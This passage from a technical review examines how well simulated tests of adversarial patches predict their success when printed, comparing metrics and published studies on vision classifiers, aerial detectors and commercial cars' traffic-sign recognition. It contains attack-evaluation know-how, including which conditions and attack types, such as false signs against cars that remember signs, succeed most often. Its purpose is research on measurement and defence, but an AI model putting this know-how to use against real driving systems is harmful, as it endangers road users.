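| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
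| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All images | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

Over all images, the simulated rate differed from the printed rate by 0.7 percentage points for the reconstruction and 6.5 for the pasted patch. Yuan and Zhang subtract this difference from 100% to get a consistency of 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for pasting.

The errors in individual cells are much larger. Calculated from the table, the mean absolute error per cell is 6.3 points for the reconstruction and 19.0 for pasting. Pasting overestimated success in two cells and underestimated it in the other six, so much of its error cancelled out in the overall rate.

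Which method looks better on average even depends on the weights. With equal weights for the eight cells, the figures in percent, also calculated from the table, are:

| Summary of the eight cells | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39.3 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Average of the two lowest cells | 10.2 | 11.1 | 15.9 |
| Lowest cell | 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Highest cell | 66.9 | 59.9 | 63.7 |
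| Printed patch's rate in that highest cell | 66.9 | 0.2 | 60.7 |

Pasting predicts the equally weighted mean slightly more accurately than the reconstruction does. It also predicts the average of the two lowest cells more accurately, but its two lowest cells are not the printed patch's two lowest. They are the cells beyond 3 metres, where the printed patch had an average success rate of 22.5%.

The last row shows how often the printed patch would work if an attacker chose the viewing conditions where each simulation gave its highest success rate. Pasting gave its highest rate, 59.85%, for views from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees off the front, where the printed patch worked 0.19% of the time. The reconstruction would also lead the attacker to conditions that aren't quite the best, but the printed patch would still work 60.71% of the time there.

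That one cell strongly affects the overall rate because it probably holds about a quarter of all the photographs. A success rate of 0.19% requires at least 513 photographs, and the total is roughly 2,100, from seven scenes with about 305 images each. At a site where people seldom pass so close to the camera at such an angle, pasting would underestimate overall success instead of overestimating it.

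Yuan and Zhang attribute the failure to a pasted patch keeping a front-facing appearance that a real one loses at a steep angle. This can't be the whole explanation, because the printed patches worked 66.89% of the time at angles over 45 degrees from 1 to 3 metres away, and a flat patch looks equally squeezed from both distances. Each cell pools results from seven objects, so the two cells may contain different objects, or different angles within the same wide range. Separate results for each object would help settle this.

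### How far the agreement extends

Within 3 metres, the reconstruction predicted the printed patches' success rate with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 21.5 for pasting. Beyond 3 metres, pasting was more accurate, with an average error of 11.4 points against 16.0 for the reconstruction. The reconstruction predicted about 1.7 times the actual success rate at that distance, which would lead a defender to overestimate the threat. Pasting underestimated the rate, so a defender relying on it would be overconfident.

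Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in driving scenes without patches. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, they compared detectors on real photographs and on renders from NeRF, another 3D reconstruction method. The detectors' outputs on the two kinds of image agreed less as the evaluation range grew. One detector, FCOS3D, lost more than half its average precision on the renders.

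A detector can fail on a rendered image because of the rendering, even with no attack present. For disappearance attacks, attack gain should therefore be measured against clean renders. Lindström and colleagues reduced the problem by training the detectors further on rendered images. This helps when the detector is meant for use in simulation, but it is less suitable for testing a system already in use, because the retrained detector is a different model and may respond differently to the patch.

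Yuan and Zhang's test also shows agreement between rates, not between results on individual images. The two overall rates are consistent with the classifier giving the same result on a photograph and its matching render in anywhere from 9% to 99% of pairs. The rates in the cells narrow this range, but agreement pair by pair would be stronger evidence. Lindström and colleagues made this kind of comparison by treating the detections on the real images as the correct answers for the renders, and then doing the reverse.

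Yuan and Zhang used the same classifier, a Vision Transformer, to design and test the patches, and they scored only targeted attacks in this experiment. Their results don't establish that a reconstruction would predict the behaviour of a detector, or of a classifier that the attacker couldn't access. They also leave changes in light, shadows, weather, motion blur and printing faults to later work. This may be the most important gap, given what Schack and colleagues and Hingun and colleagues found about light.

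### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene to estimate a patch's operational envelope. In the notation for the success indicator, it is

$$\mathcal{E}=\{t\in\mathcal{T}: s(t)=1\}.$$

The expected success rate is the probability that a randomly drawn condition falls inside the envelope $\mathcal{E}$. Success under every condition means that $\mathcal{E}$ covers the whole transformation family, and success under the chosen condition means that $\mathcal{E}$ isn't empty. The envelope is therefore enough to calculate all three measures, except that the expected success rate also requires weights for the conditions.

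To estimate envelopes on a larger scale, the researchers reconstructed 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. They varied nine properties of the view, such as distance, height and camera direction. For each property they used 91 values, with three noise variants of each, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. They changed one property at a time, so the results are cross-sections of the envelope through the anchor view. These wouldn't show whether a patch that tolerates a steep angle and a long distance separately also tolerates them together.

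Targeted attacks usually worked near the anchor view and became much weaker away from it. Rolling the camera around its line of sight had little effect, because the patch kept its size and shape in the image. The envelopes were lopsided in the street scenes because the anchor view already showed the sign from one side. Moving the camera one way made the view steeper, and moving it the other way made it more frontal. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR had different envelopes in the same scenes.

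EOT had the largest effect of the design methods compared. Without it, patches had almost no success away from the anchor view. Simulating rotations of up to 20 degrees and scaling from 0.7 to 1.25 times during design widened the envelope considerably, but wider ranges brought no consistent gain. Nearly all the benefit came from the geometric changes. Patches designed with only simulated blur, noise and compression, or only reduced camera resolution, hardly worked. Penalties that favour smooth patterns or printable colours made little difference.

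The printable-colour result deserves the most caution, because the renders don't simulate printing. The reconstruction copies the digital patch, so a pattern with unprintable colours loses nothing, and the test can't measure the main benefit of the penalty. The street-scene results also call for caution, because a camera on a car usually sees a traffic sign from more than 3 metres away, the range in which the reconstruction overestimated success on the printed patches. Yuan and Zhang say they concentrate on near and medium distances for this reason, but they give distances in the large test as multiples of the anchor distance, not in metres.

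In a further test, a patch designed for an object in one scene was moved to an object of the same kind in another scene, such as from one book to another. Its success fell almost to the rate without any patch. Even a perfect reconstruction of one site may therefore be little help in predicting the same patch's success elsewhere.

### Where to take the photographs

A tester who can take only a few physical photographs should take them under the conditions where a simulation error would change the decision. The cells with the highest and lowest simulated success rates are good candidates. A few dozen photographs in the cell where pasting gave its highest rate would have exposed its largest error.

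Comparing two simulations can also help show where they are unreliable. In Yuan and Zhang's table, the pasted patch and the reconstruction differed by more than 25 points in four of the eight cells: the two close cells beyond 15 degrees and the two cells beyond 3 metres. Those four cells contain each method's two largest errors. In the other four, the reconstruction was off by at most 5.3 points. Eight cells from one study can't establish a general rule, and two simulations can agree but both be wrong. That could have happened here with the printed patch, because both simulations used the same render of the clean scene and neither included a printer.

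## Which metric best predicts success on a printed object?

"Predicts" can refer to three different tasks. A defender may want to forecast how often a printed patch will work over a month. An attacker who has ten designs but can print only one needs to rank them. Someone deciding where to stand, or where to put a camera, needs to know which conditions the patch works in. A metric can be good at one task and bad at another. If every design worked half as often when printed as in simulation, the simulated rates would be poor forecasts but would rank the designs perfectly.

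The mean is the natural forecast if viewing conditions in use have the same distribution as in the test and the simulated rates are accurate. Patch A's tail average over the worst 40% of conditions is 0.50, so using it as a forecast would underestimate the true rate of 0.78 by 28 points. The tail average is more useful as a lower bound on the success rate at sites where no cell is more than 2.5 times as likely as in the test. This bound also depends on the simulation's accuracy, and drops to 0.40 if the simulated rates could be up to 10 points too high in any cell.

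Finding where an adversarial example succeeds requires the success rate in each cell, because neither the mean nor a tail average shows which cells produced it. Yuan and Zhang therefore test whether a fixed patch remains effective under each observation condition.

It is less clear which metric ranks designs best, and only physical tests can settle it. The mean has the advantage if the test and the site have the same distribution of viewing conditions. But a printed object also faces disturbances that the simulation left out, such as wrong colours or glare, and a design that barely works in the harder simulated conditions may fail when they are added. A tail average could then rank printed designs better than the mean does, even when the ranking is by average success. However, the tail may consist of conditions that never occur at the site, and a tail average is harder to estimate.

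### Designing for the most harmful transformations

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, altered the shapes of 3D objects to fool point-cloud classifiers, which label an object from the positions of points on its surface. They compared EOT with a method they call maxima over transformation (MaxOT). Leaving out the penalties that keep the shape natural, MaxOT solves

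$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\mathcal{T}^*\subset\mathcal{T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\in\mathcal{T}^*}\big[L(t(x'),y^*)\big].$$

Here $L$ is a loss that is low when the classifier favours the target label $y^*$, and $\mathcal{T}^*$ is a subset of the transformation family. The program picks a starting transformation and adjusts it, for example by changing the angles of a rotation, to raise the loss. It repeats this until it has a set of transformations that give a high loss, then changes the shape to lower the average loss over the set. It chooses each starting transformation by fitting a statistical model to the losses measured so far and picking one where the predicted loss is high or the prediction is very uncertain.

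Miao and colleagues use a set because the loss has many separate peaks, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotated and shifted images. If $\mathcal{T}^*$ had to contain a fixed share $\alpha$ of a transformation distribution, the inner maximum would be the CVaR of the loss. MaxOT instead searches for individual bad transformations, so it has the form of a tail average but does not specify $\alpha$.

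In simulated tests with rotations, MaxOT had a higher success rate than EOT on all three classifiers: 82.50% versus 76.20% on PointNet, 84.14% versus 74.28% on PointNet++, and 72.40% versus 65.72% on DGCNN. The two methods distorted the shapes by almost the same amount, so the higher success rates didn't come from more conspicuous changes. The researchers then randomly selected 50 MaxOT objects and the 50 corresponding EOT objects, printed them, and scanned the prints in 3D. The table gives the success rates on PointNet, in percent.

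| Method | Simulated | Printed and scanned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.20 | 72.36 | −3.84 |
| MaxOT | 82.50 | 80.12 | −2.38 |

The simulated means predicted the physical success rates well and ranked the two methods correctly. But the 7.8-point physical gap between the methods is uncertain. With one trial per object, its standard error would be about 8.5 points, ignoring the pairing of objects. The researchers can't have scored each of the 50 objects just once, because neither physical rate is a multiple of 2%, but the number of trials is unclear. Repeated trials would do little to reduce the uncertainty if each object either always worked or never did.

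Pairing should help because it removes the differences between easy and hard original shapes. However, if each object either always succeeded or always failed, a gap of 7.8 points would be about four objects out of 50. Even if only those four pairs had different results, and MaxOT did better in all four, a difference at least that lopsided in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight.

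Using a 3D scanner also made success easier to predict. The scanner records shape, so printed colours and changing light hardly matter, though they caused large errors in simulations of patches.

The study's main limitation for choosing a metric is that it compares two ways of making attacks only by their mean success rate. MaxOT had the better mean and, because it is optimised against the worst transformations, probably would have had the better tail average too. If so, it would rank first on both metrics, and its success on printed objects doesn't show which metric is the better predictor. A more informative study would compare attacks like Patches A and B, where one has the better mean and the other has the better tail average.

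### A digital ranking that reversed on paper

An older experiment shows that a mean over the wrong conditions can rank attacks badly. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) faintly altered ImageNet pictures, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Indoor lighting and the camera's exact position varied, but the camera always pointed roughly straight at the page. A program cropped each picture from the photograph and passed it to the classifier Inception-v3.

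"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compares three methods of making adversarial examples. The fast method changes every pixel in a single step, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The basic iterative method takes many small steps instead. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label that the classifier ranked least likely for the original picture. None of the three methods simulates printing or photography when computing the changes.

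The table shows the results when the methods could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels. Results outside the last column come from 102 randomly chosen pictures per method, although the photographed results leave out a few that the program couldn't crop. An attack succeeds here if the classifier gives any wrong label. *Survival* is the share of digital successes that still fooled the classifier after printing and photography, counting only pictures that it had labelled correctly before the attack. All figures are percentages, except the gain, which is in percentage points.

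| Method | Success, digital | Success, photographed | Gain, photographed | Survival, random pictures | Survival, confident successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 63.7 | 63.6 | 43.4 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| Basic iterative | 71.6 | 51.0 | 23.9 | 59.6 | 40.0 |
| Least likely class | 99.0 | 40.0 | 11.1 | 27.8 | 12.5 |

The least-likely-class method came first digitally but last in photographs at all four strengths of change tested. The order of the fast and basic iterative methods varied with the strength. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

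The last column comes from a separate test of whether an attacker can do better by choosing which pictures to print. The researchers kept only pictures for which the digital attack worked and the classifier gave its wrong label a probability of at least 0.8. At every strength, this raised survival for the fast method but lowered it for both iterative methods. High digital confidence in the wrong label therefore predicted lower survival in eight of the twelve combinations of method and strength. Selection could still help the attacker by removing pictures on which the digital attack had failed. For the basic iterative method, attack gain in the photographs rose from 24 to 33 points even though survival fell.

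Ranking attacks by their margins on the unaltered file may be unreliable, because those margins may mostly reflect how precisely each attack fits that file. Margins measured under simulated transformations could be more useful, but this experiment didn't test that.

Kurakin and colleagues tested survival under simulated changes to brightness and contrast, blur, noise and JPEG compression, using 1,000 pictures. The fast method survived best and the least-likely-class method worst, as in the photographs. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 20% of the least-likely-class examples, but blur, noise and compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples. Since the least-likely-class method succeeded on almost every picture digitally, it would probably have ranked first by mean success under brightness and contrast changes alone. The simulation therefore has to include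 the disturbances that separate the methods when the examples are printed, whichever summary metric the tester uses.

### Good agreement on average, less in detail

The physical part of *ImageNet-Patch* ranks classifiers rather than attacks. The researchers photographed ten printed patches, each in three positions on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, and ran the 90 photographs through 15 classifiers. They conclude that the printed patches were weaker than the digital ones but gave similar results, though they did not calculate how closely the two sets of results agree. The table shows averages of the published rates, in percent, at which classifiers gave the target label.

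| Classifiers | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Three used to design the patches | 43.2 | 22.6 |
| Twelve others | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| All fifteen | 12.1 | 9.6 |

The digital mean seems to forecast average success across all 15 classifiers well, but its forecast for a particular classifier can be much worse. It was almost twice the actual value for the three classifiers that the patches were designed to fool, and too low for the rest.

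Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from the published tables, the correlation between digital and printed success rates is 0.78. It falls to 0.66 without the three classifiers used in the design, which ranked high in both tests.

The definition of success matters even more. The rank correlation over the 15 classifiers is 0.81 if any wrong label counts as a success, but only 0.31 for attack gain, which subtracts the errors on objects without a patch. So part of the agreement in raw failure rates seems to come from some classifiers making more mistakes in general. Attack gain is also flawed here, because some classifiers misclassified the bare objects in about two thirds of the photographs, which left few correct classifications for the patch to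 change. With only three objects, difficulty with a lemon can also change a classifier's rank. These figures can't establish which definition is best, but they show that a high rank correlation may be a poor measure of the patches' effect.

*ImageNet-Patch* reports averages over the ten patches, so its tables don't show whether the strongest digital patch was also the strongest on paper. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* ranks defences rather than attacks, and found that those that did well digitally generally did well against printed patches too. One exception was PAD, which fell behind several other defences in the physical test because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

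### Aerial tests with two metrics, or too few trials

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car, and the stronger attack differed on two digital metrics. The average relative drop in objectness (the detector's confidence that a box contains an object) was 85.5% for the strips and 72.6% for the roof patch. But the roof patch lowered average precision slightly more, from 56.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for the strips.

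When printed, the roof patch was clearly stronger than the strips. In two comparisons with a stationary car in the sun, the detector's objectness score fell to 25% and 29% of its usual value with the roof patch, but only to 43% and 75% with the strips. Digital average precision therefore predicted the stronger attack and the digital drop in objectness didn't, even though the researchers measured the physical result in objectness. But this is only one choice between two attacks on one detector, and a metric would be right half the time by chance. The digital difference of 1.5 points in average precision also didn't indicate how large the physical difference would be.

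A test can completely fail to predict success on a printed object if it omits the conditions in which the object will be used. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches were ineffective against aerial detectors, although the digital patches had worked well, including on pictures from the same desert site. It suggests that the patch's size in the image changed greatly between the digital and physical tests.

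A physical test can also be too small to show whether a forecast failed. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the colours a particular printer could produce and designed roof decals using only those. The attack targeted segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and had a simulated success rate of 12.1%. Tests with printed decals detected no effect, but the upper confidence bound on the physical success rate was 13.3%. Because that bound is above 12.1%, the tests can't rule out either that the decals had no effect or that they worked as often as the simulation predicted.

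If 21 independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 13.3%. Lowering the bound to 6%, about half the simulated rate, would take 49 failures in a row. In simulated images taken from almost directly above, one decal worked 69.1% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Low flights are therefore a more efficient way to test whether the decal works at all, because even a few trials would probably produce a success if the simulation is right. Measuring the average rate still requires flights at every altitude.

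### A test that could decide

No published study seems to have scored many attacks with several metrics and checked which metric best predicts their success on printed objects. Researchers have long proposed alternatives to the mean. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the share of fooled frames as the usual measure and proposes a new effectiveness score for different environmental conditions. But a new score is a better predictor only if it forecasts or ranks physical results more accurately than the old one.

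The test would need many attacks. With 15, a rank correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.93. With 50, the interval narrows to about 0.67 to 0.88. The designs should come from several methods and include many pairs that the mean and the tail average rank in opposite orders, since pairs ranked the same way by both can't show which metric predicts better. A tester can easily find such pairs by simulating several hundred designs, and then print a selection.

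The researchers should choose the metrics and their settings before taking any photographs, because if they choose afterwards, they might find an impressive correlation by luck. With 15 attacks and 20 independent metrics that predict nothing, the best metric would still have a correlation of about 0.5 on average. The list might include the mean with stated weights, the lowest and highest cell values, the level reached in 80% of cells, CVaR at one or two values of $\alpha$, and the average margin. Digital success without transformations would be a useful baseline.

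Every design then needs physical trials under the same conditions, with a harmless patch of the same size as a control. The order of the designs should be random, so that one method doesn't get all the morning light. Each design also needs several prints, because photographs of one print tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two photographs of the same print is $r$, then $m$ photographs of it carry as much information as

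$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. At $r=0.3$, 100 photographs of five prints are worth about 15 independent photographs, while 100 photographs of 20 prints are worth about 45.

The error estimates have to reflect this clustering. One way is to draw samples of whole objects at random with replacement, recalculate the result for each sample, and see how much it varies. Shrestha and colleagues did this by vehicle in their simulations, but they had only three test vehicles. On average, one sample in nine consists of the same vehicle three times, so the resulting intervals are of limited use.

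Each of the three tasks needs its own score. For forecasts, researchers can calculate the average error and check calibration, for example whether attacks with a predicted success rate of 70% work about 70% of the time. To score how well the simulation locates success, they can take the cell it rates highest and subtract that cell's physical success rate from the rate of the best physical cell. The difference is how much success rate an attacker would lose by using the simulation to choose the cell.

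For ranking, they can use Spearman's correlation together with a measure that gives more weight to costly mistakes. Robotics researchers use the mean maximum rank violation. If $p_i$ is the physical success rate of attack $i$, and there are $N$ attacks, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\ |p_i-p_j|\,v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the metric puts attacks $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two attacks with physical rates of 60% and 62% adds little to this score, but swapping two with rates of 20% and 80% adds a lot. Spearman's correlation doesn't use the size of these differences.

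Researchers should also vary the physical outcome, because judging every metric only by how well it predicts the physical mean favors the simulated mean. They should reweight the physical cells to represent other sites and compare the metrics on those too. The most interesting result would be if a simulated tail average ranked the physical means better than the simulated mean does, because that would support the idea that robustness to hard simulated conditions carries over to disturbances nobody simulated.

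No metric can achieve a perfect score, because the measured physical success rates contain random errors too. Researchers could estimate the limit by splitting each design's prints into two groups and checking how well the physical ranking of designs in one group predicts the ranking in the other.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is a good model for much of this. It compares five robot-control models on up to nine matched tasks in three simulators and on a real robot, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. It separately varies the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects. The average rank correlation with the real results was 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. In a single ranking, five models in random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, so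 a patch study should compare many more than five attacks.

The same researchers checked whether the simulated robots failed for the same reasons as the real ones. Unfamiliar objects reduced the real robots' performance most, followed by changes in layout. Of the three simulators, only the one with the highest average correlation reproduced this pattern. The equivalent check for patches would be whether distance, angle and light weaken the printed attack in the same order as the simulated one. In a further experiment, the researchers raised the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 by first training the robot models on a little data from that simulator. This is less suitable for patches, because further training changes the model under attack and possibly its weaknesses.

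Some of the necessary data may already exist. *APRICOT* reports digital and physical results for the same printed patches, broken down by size, shape and viewing angle. But its digital test placed each patch in only 15 pictures, so the standard error of a patch's success rate can be as high as 13 percentage points, too high for a reliable tail average. The physical test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* averages only 18 frames per patch (540 frames for 30 patches).

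New measurements could use the cardboard figure with a screen from *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. The screen can switch between 50 designs without anyone moving the figure or the lamps, which makes matched trials much easier to run. But the screen skips the printing step, and it emits light whereas paper reflects it, so researchers would still have to print some of the designs and check that the ranking stays the same.

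## How does success on single frames carry over to a filmed encounter?

A car approaching a road sign takes many pictures of it, and its software combines the results before the car displays a speed limit or brakes. The usual measure for video is the share of frames in which the attack fools the model, but the chance that the system makes a mistake during a whole encounter also depends on how it combines the frames and whether errors tend to occur together.

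### Three rules over 30 frames

Suppose a sign is visible in 30 frames as the camera approaches, and the system retains any sign it has detected. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must then succeed in all 30 frames. If the attack works in 90% of frames and its results are independent from frame to frame, the chance of hiding the sign is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If the attack either works in every frame or fails in every frame, the chance is 90%.

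To make the same system report a false sign, an attack has to succeed in only one frame. If it has a 10% chance in each frame and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 frames is $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. If the frames all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10%. The table also includes a case between these two and a system that decides by the majority of frames.

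| How the frames behave | Hide a sign, every frame needed (90% per frame) | Hide a sign, majority needed (90% per frame) | Create a false sign, one frame needed (10% per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 100% | 96% |
| Five groups of six identical frames | 59% | 99% | 41% |
| All identical | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The system's rule therefore determines which summary of the frames matters. With memory, hiding a sign depends on the minimum success across frames, and creating one depends on the maximum. With a majority vote, the attack works if the mean success over the approach is above one half. On a system with memory and independent frames, a pattern that creates a sign in 10% of frames can be far more dangerous than one that hides a sign in 90%. To hide a sign in 90% of approaches, an attacker would need to fool 99.6% of the frames.

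The success rate can also change during the approach. A patch that works in the first 27 frames and always fails in the last three succeeds in 90% of frames but never hides the sign for the whole approach. A false sign that works only in the last three frames succeeds in 10% of them but appears in every approach. Without more information, a 90% success rate per frame is compatible with hiding the sign throughout 0% to 90% of approaches, and a 10% rate is compatible with creating a false sign in 10% to 100% of them.

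### How much frames depend on each other

In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 proposal, the researchers filmed a green vase behind a small printed patch. They combined five distances, two patch positions and two kinds of lamp into 20 scenes, and recorded 500 frames in each. With three adversarial patches, there were 60 combinations of patch and scene. In 39 of them, the detector YOLOv2 returned either exactly 500 detections of the vase or none. The outcome depended mostly on the scene, so recording more frames of the same scene added little information.

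For the strongest patch, the published counts imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the results for two frames of the same scene. If we treat the 20 scenes as random draws, the patch's 10,000 frames give as much information about its average success rate as roughly 25 independent photographs. The camera and vase stood still, so frames from a moving car would differ more, at least between the beginning and end of an approach.

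The researchers propose scoring a patch by its average attack gain, weighting each scene equally. The three adversarial patches scored 0.54, 0.42 and 0.13, and a plain white square scored 0.24, higher than the weakest of them. Because the score is a mean, a patch can score well and still fail in some scenes. The strongest patch left the vase visible in all 500 frames of two scenes, so a system with memory that passed through either scene would have registered the vase.

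### A real car in 2019

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, scored each drive-by once, using the output of the car's own sign recognition system. They altered speed limit signs so that a classifier would misread the speed. To choose which signs to print, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly.

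They then picked a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so in almost every lap. For most signs, the chance of working on the next lap was therefore close to either 0% or 100%, so 40% would be a poor estimate of that chance for any particular sign.

The fall from over 90% of views to 40% of signs can't be attributed to how the car combines frames, because the car also used a different, unknown recognition program. The result also depended on the definition of success. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system showed the attacker's chosen speed or froze for about a minute, and as a failure if it ignored the sign. An attacker who wanted the driver to miss the speed limit would count ignored signs as successes too.

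### Commercial cars that remember signs

Newer cars have proved harder to fool, at least for attacks that hide signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published methods on four car models from 2023 and 2024 (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025). They used two publicly available detectors to design patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign. They drove past each printed sign three times and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

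The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations, and it worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the patches were not designed for. Those earlier rates also did not predict which method would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but worked in none of its ten combinations, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and worked in one.

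Three runs are too few to establish the success rate of a single combination. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate of 29%, and three failures with a rate of 71%. A confidence interval can be calculated even when a combination's results don't vary, although Wang and colleagues argue that statistical significance can't be. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, because the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs.

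To find out why the attacks failed, the researchers tested the cars' memory. They showed a clean sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually retains a detection for at most 3 seconds. The three cars apparently store a sign with its location until they have passed it, a behavior the researchers call *spatial memorization*.

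Wang and colleagues consider the cars' memory of signs a major factor in the low success rate, but their results suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. The one car without such memory resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks fooled a car that has it. The patches may have transferred badly to most of the cars' detectors.

The low test speed probably also made the sign harder to hide. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, so a car took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, instead of a little over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If a patch had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign during each second, it would succeed over the whole distance 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The true difference would be smaller, because the camera's view changes less from one second to the next at low speed.

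### Scores for systems with memory

Few researchers can test on several cars, so Wang and colleagues also propose calculating encounter-level success from frame-level rates. Let $d$ be the distance from which the system normally detects the clean sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the time the system needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains $m=d/(vt)$ periods in which it could do so. The tester divides the distance into $n$ equal segments and measures the share of fooled frames $f_i$ in each. The scores for hiding a sign (SysHA) and for making a false one appear (SysAA) are

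$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}.$$

The formulas use $f_i$ as the chance that the attack works throughout a period, and they assume that the periods are independent. This means the attack works on every frame in a period or on none, as in the middle row of the 30-frame table. If an attack never works in one of two segments and always works in the other, its mean success rate is 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

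The researchers reprinted the three hiding attacks and measured frame-level success from 0 to 30 metres. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of 0.05 to 1 second. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Mean, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Mean, six other detectors | SysHA, six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
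| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

RP2 had a lower SysHA on its own detector than on the other six, even though it worked in more frames there. It worked in only 10% of its own detector's frames between 5 and 10 metres, which lowered the whole product. RP2 probably worked at almost every distance on some of the other six. Applying the formula to the six detectors' average frame rates would give only about 4%, so the tester has to calculate SysHA for each detector before averaging.

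SysHA also depends heavily on the memorisation time. At 30 mph, SIB's published rates give a SysHA of 70% if the system needs a full second and 0.1% if it needs only 0.05 seconds, about one frame. The experiment with the parked cars showed only that one second is enough. An average over 20 possible times therefore roughly summarises this uncertainty and shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular car.

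The effect is reversed for false signs. On the detector SIB was designed for, its false stop sign fooled only about a third as many frames as its hiding patch, but the false sign scored 87.6% on SysAA, while the hiding patch scored 45.1% on SysHA. High scores also leave little room for improvement. A design with a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances raised a false sign's success rate on single frames from below 70% to above 80%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

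When the attacker wants one sign read as another, the outcome depends on which label the system keeps, so neither the minimum nor the maximum applies. If the system keeps the first label it assigns, the farthest part of the approach matters. If later labels replace earlier ones, the part nearest the sign matters for a speed limit. Wang and colleagues leave the question of which rule cars use to later work.

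Tests of false signs on commercial cars fit the prediction that these attacks are easier than hiding a real sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that detectors take for road signs but most people don't. Two commercial cars displayed the false speed limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of drive-bys, with ten runs per scenario and the memory cleared between runs. This rate can't be compared directly with the 6.67% for hiding, because the methods and signs differed. Ma and colleagues also infer from the memory effect that their false stop sign, which worked in 47.8% of frames at night, would reach 100% on a system with memory, but they ran the commercial tests on a sunny afternoon.

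### Which frames come in time to brake

A self-driving car must detect a stop sign early enough to stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied five combinations of hiding attack and detector. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 down to 4 metres and measured the detection rate in nine distance ranges. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly dropped detections to match those rates. The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

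Little of RP2's 71.2% success rate against the detector YOLOv2 came from the patch. YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine ranges, it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the patch added less than 5 percentage points.

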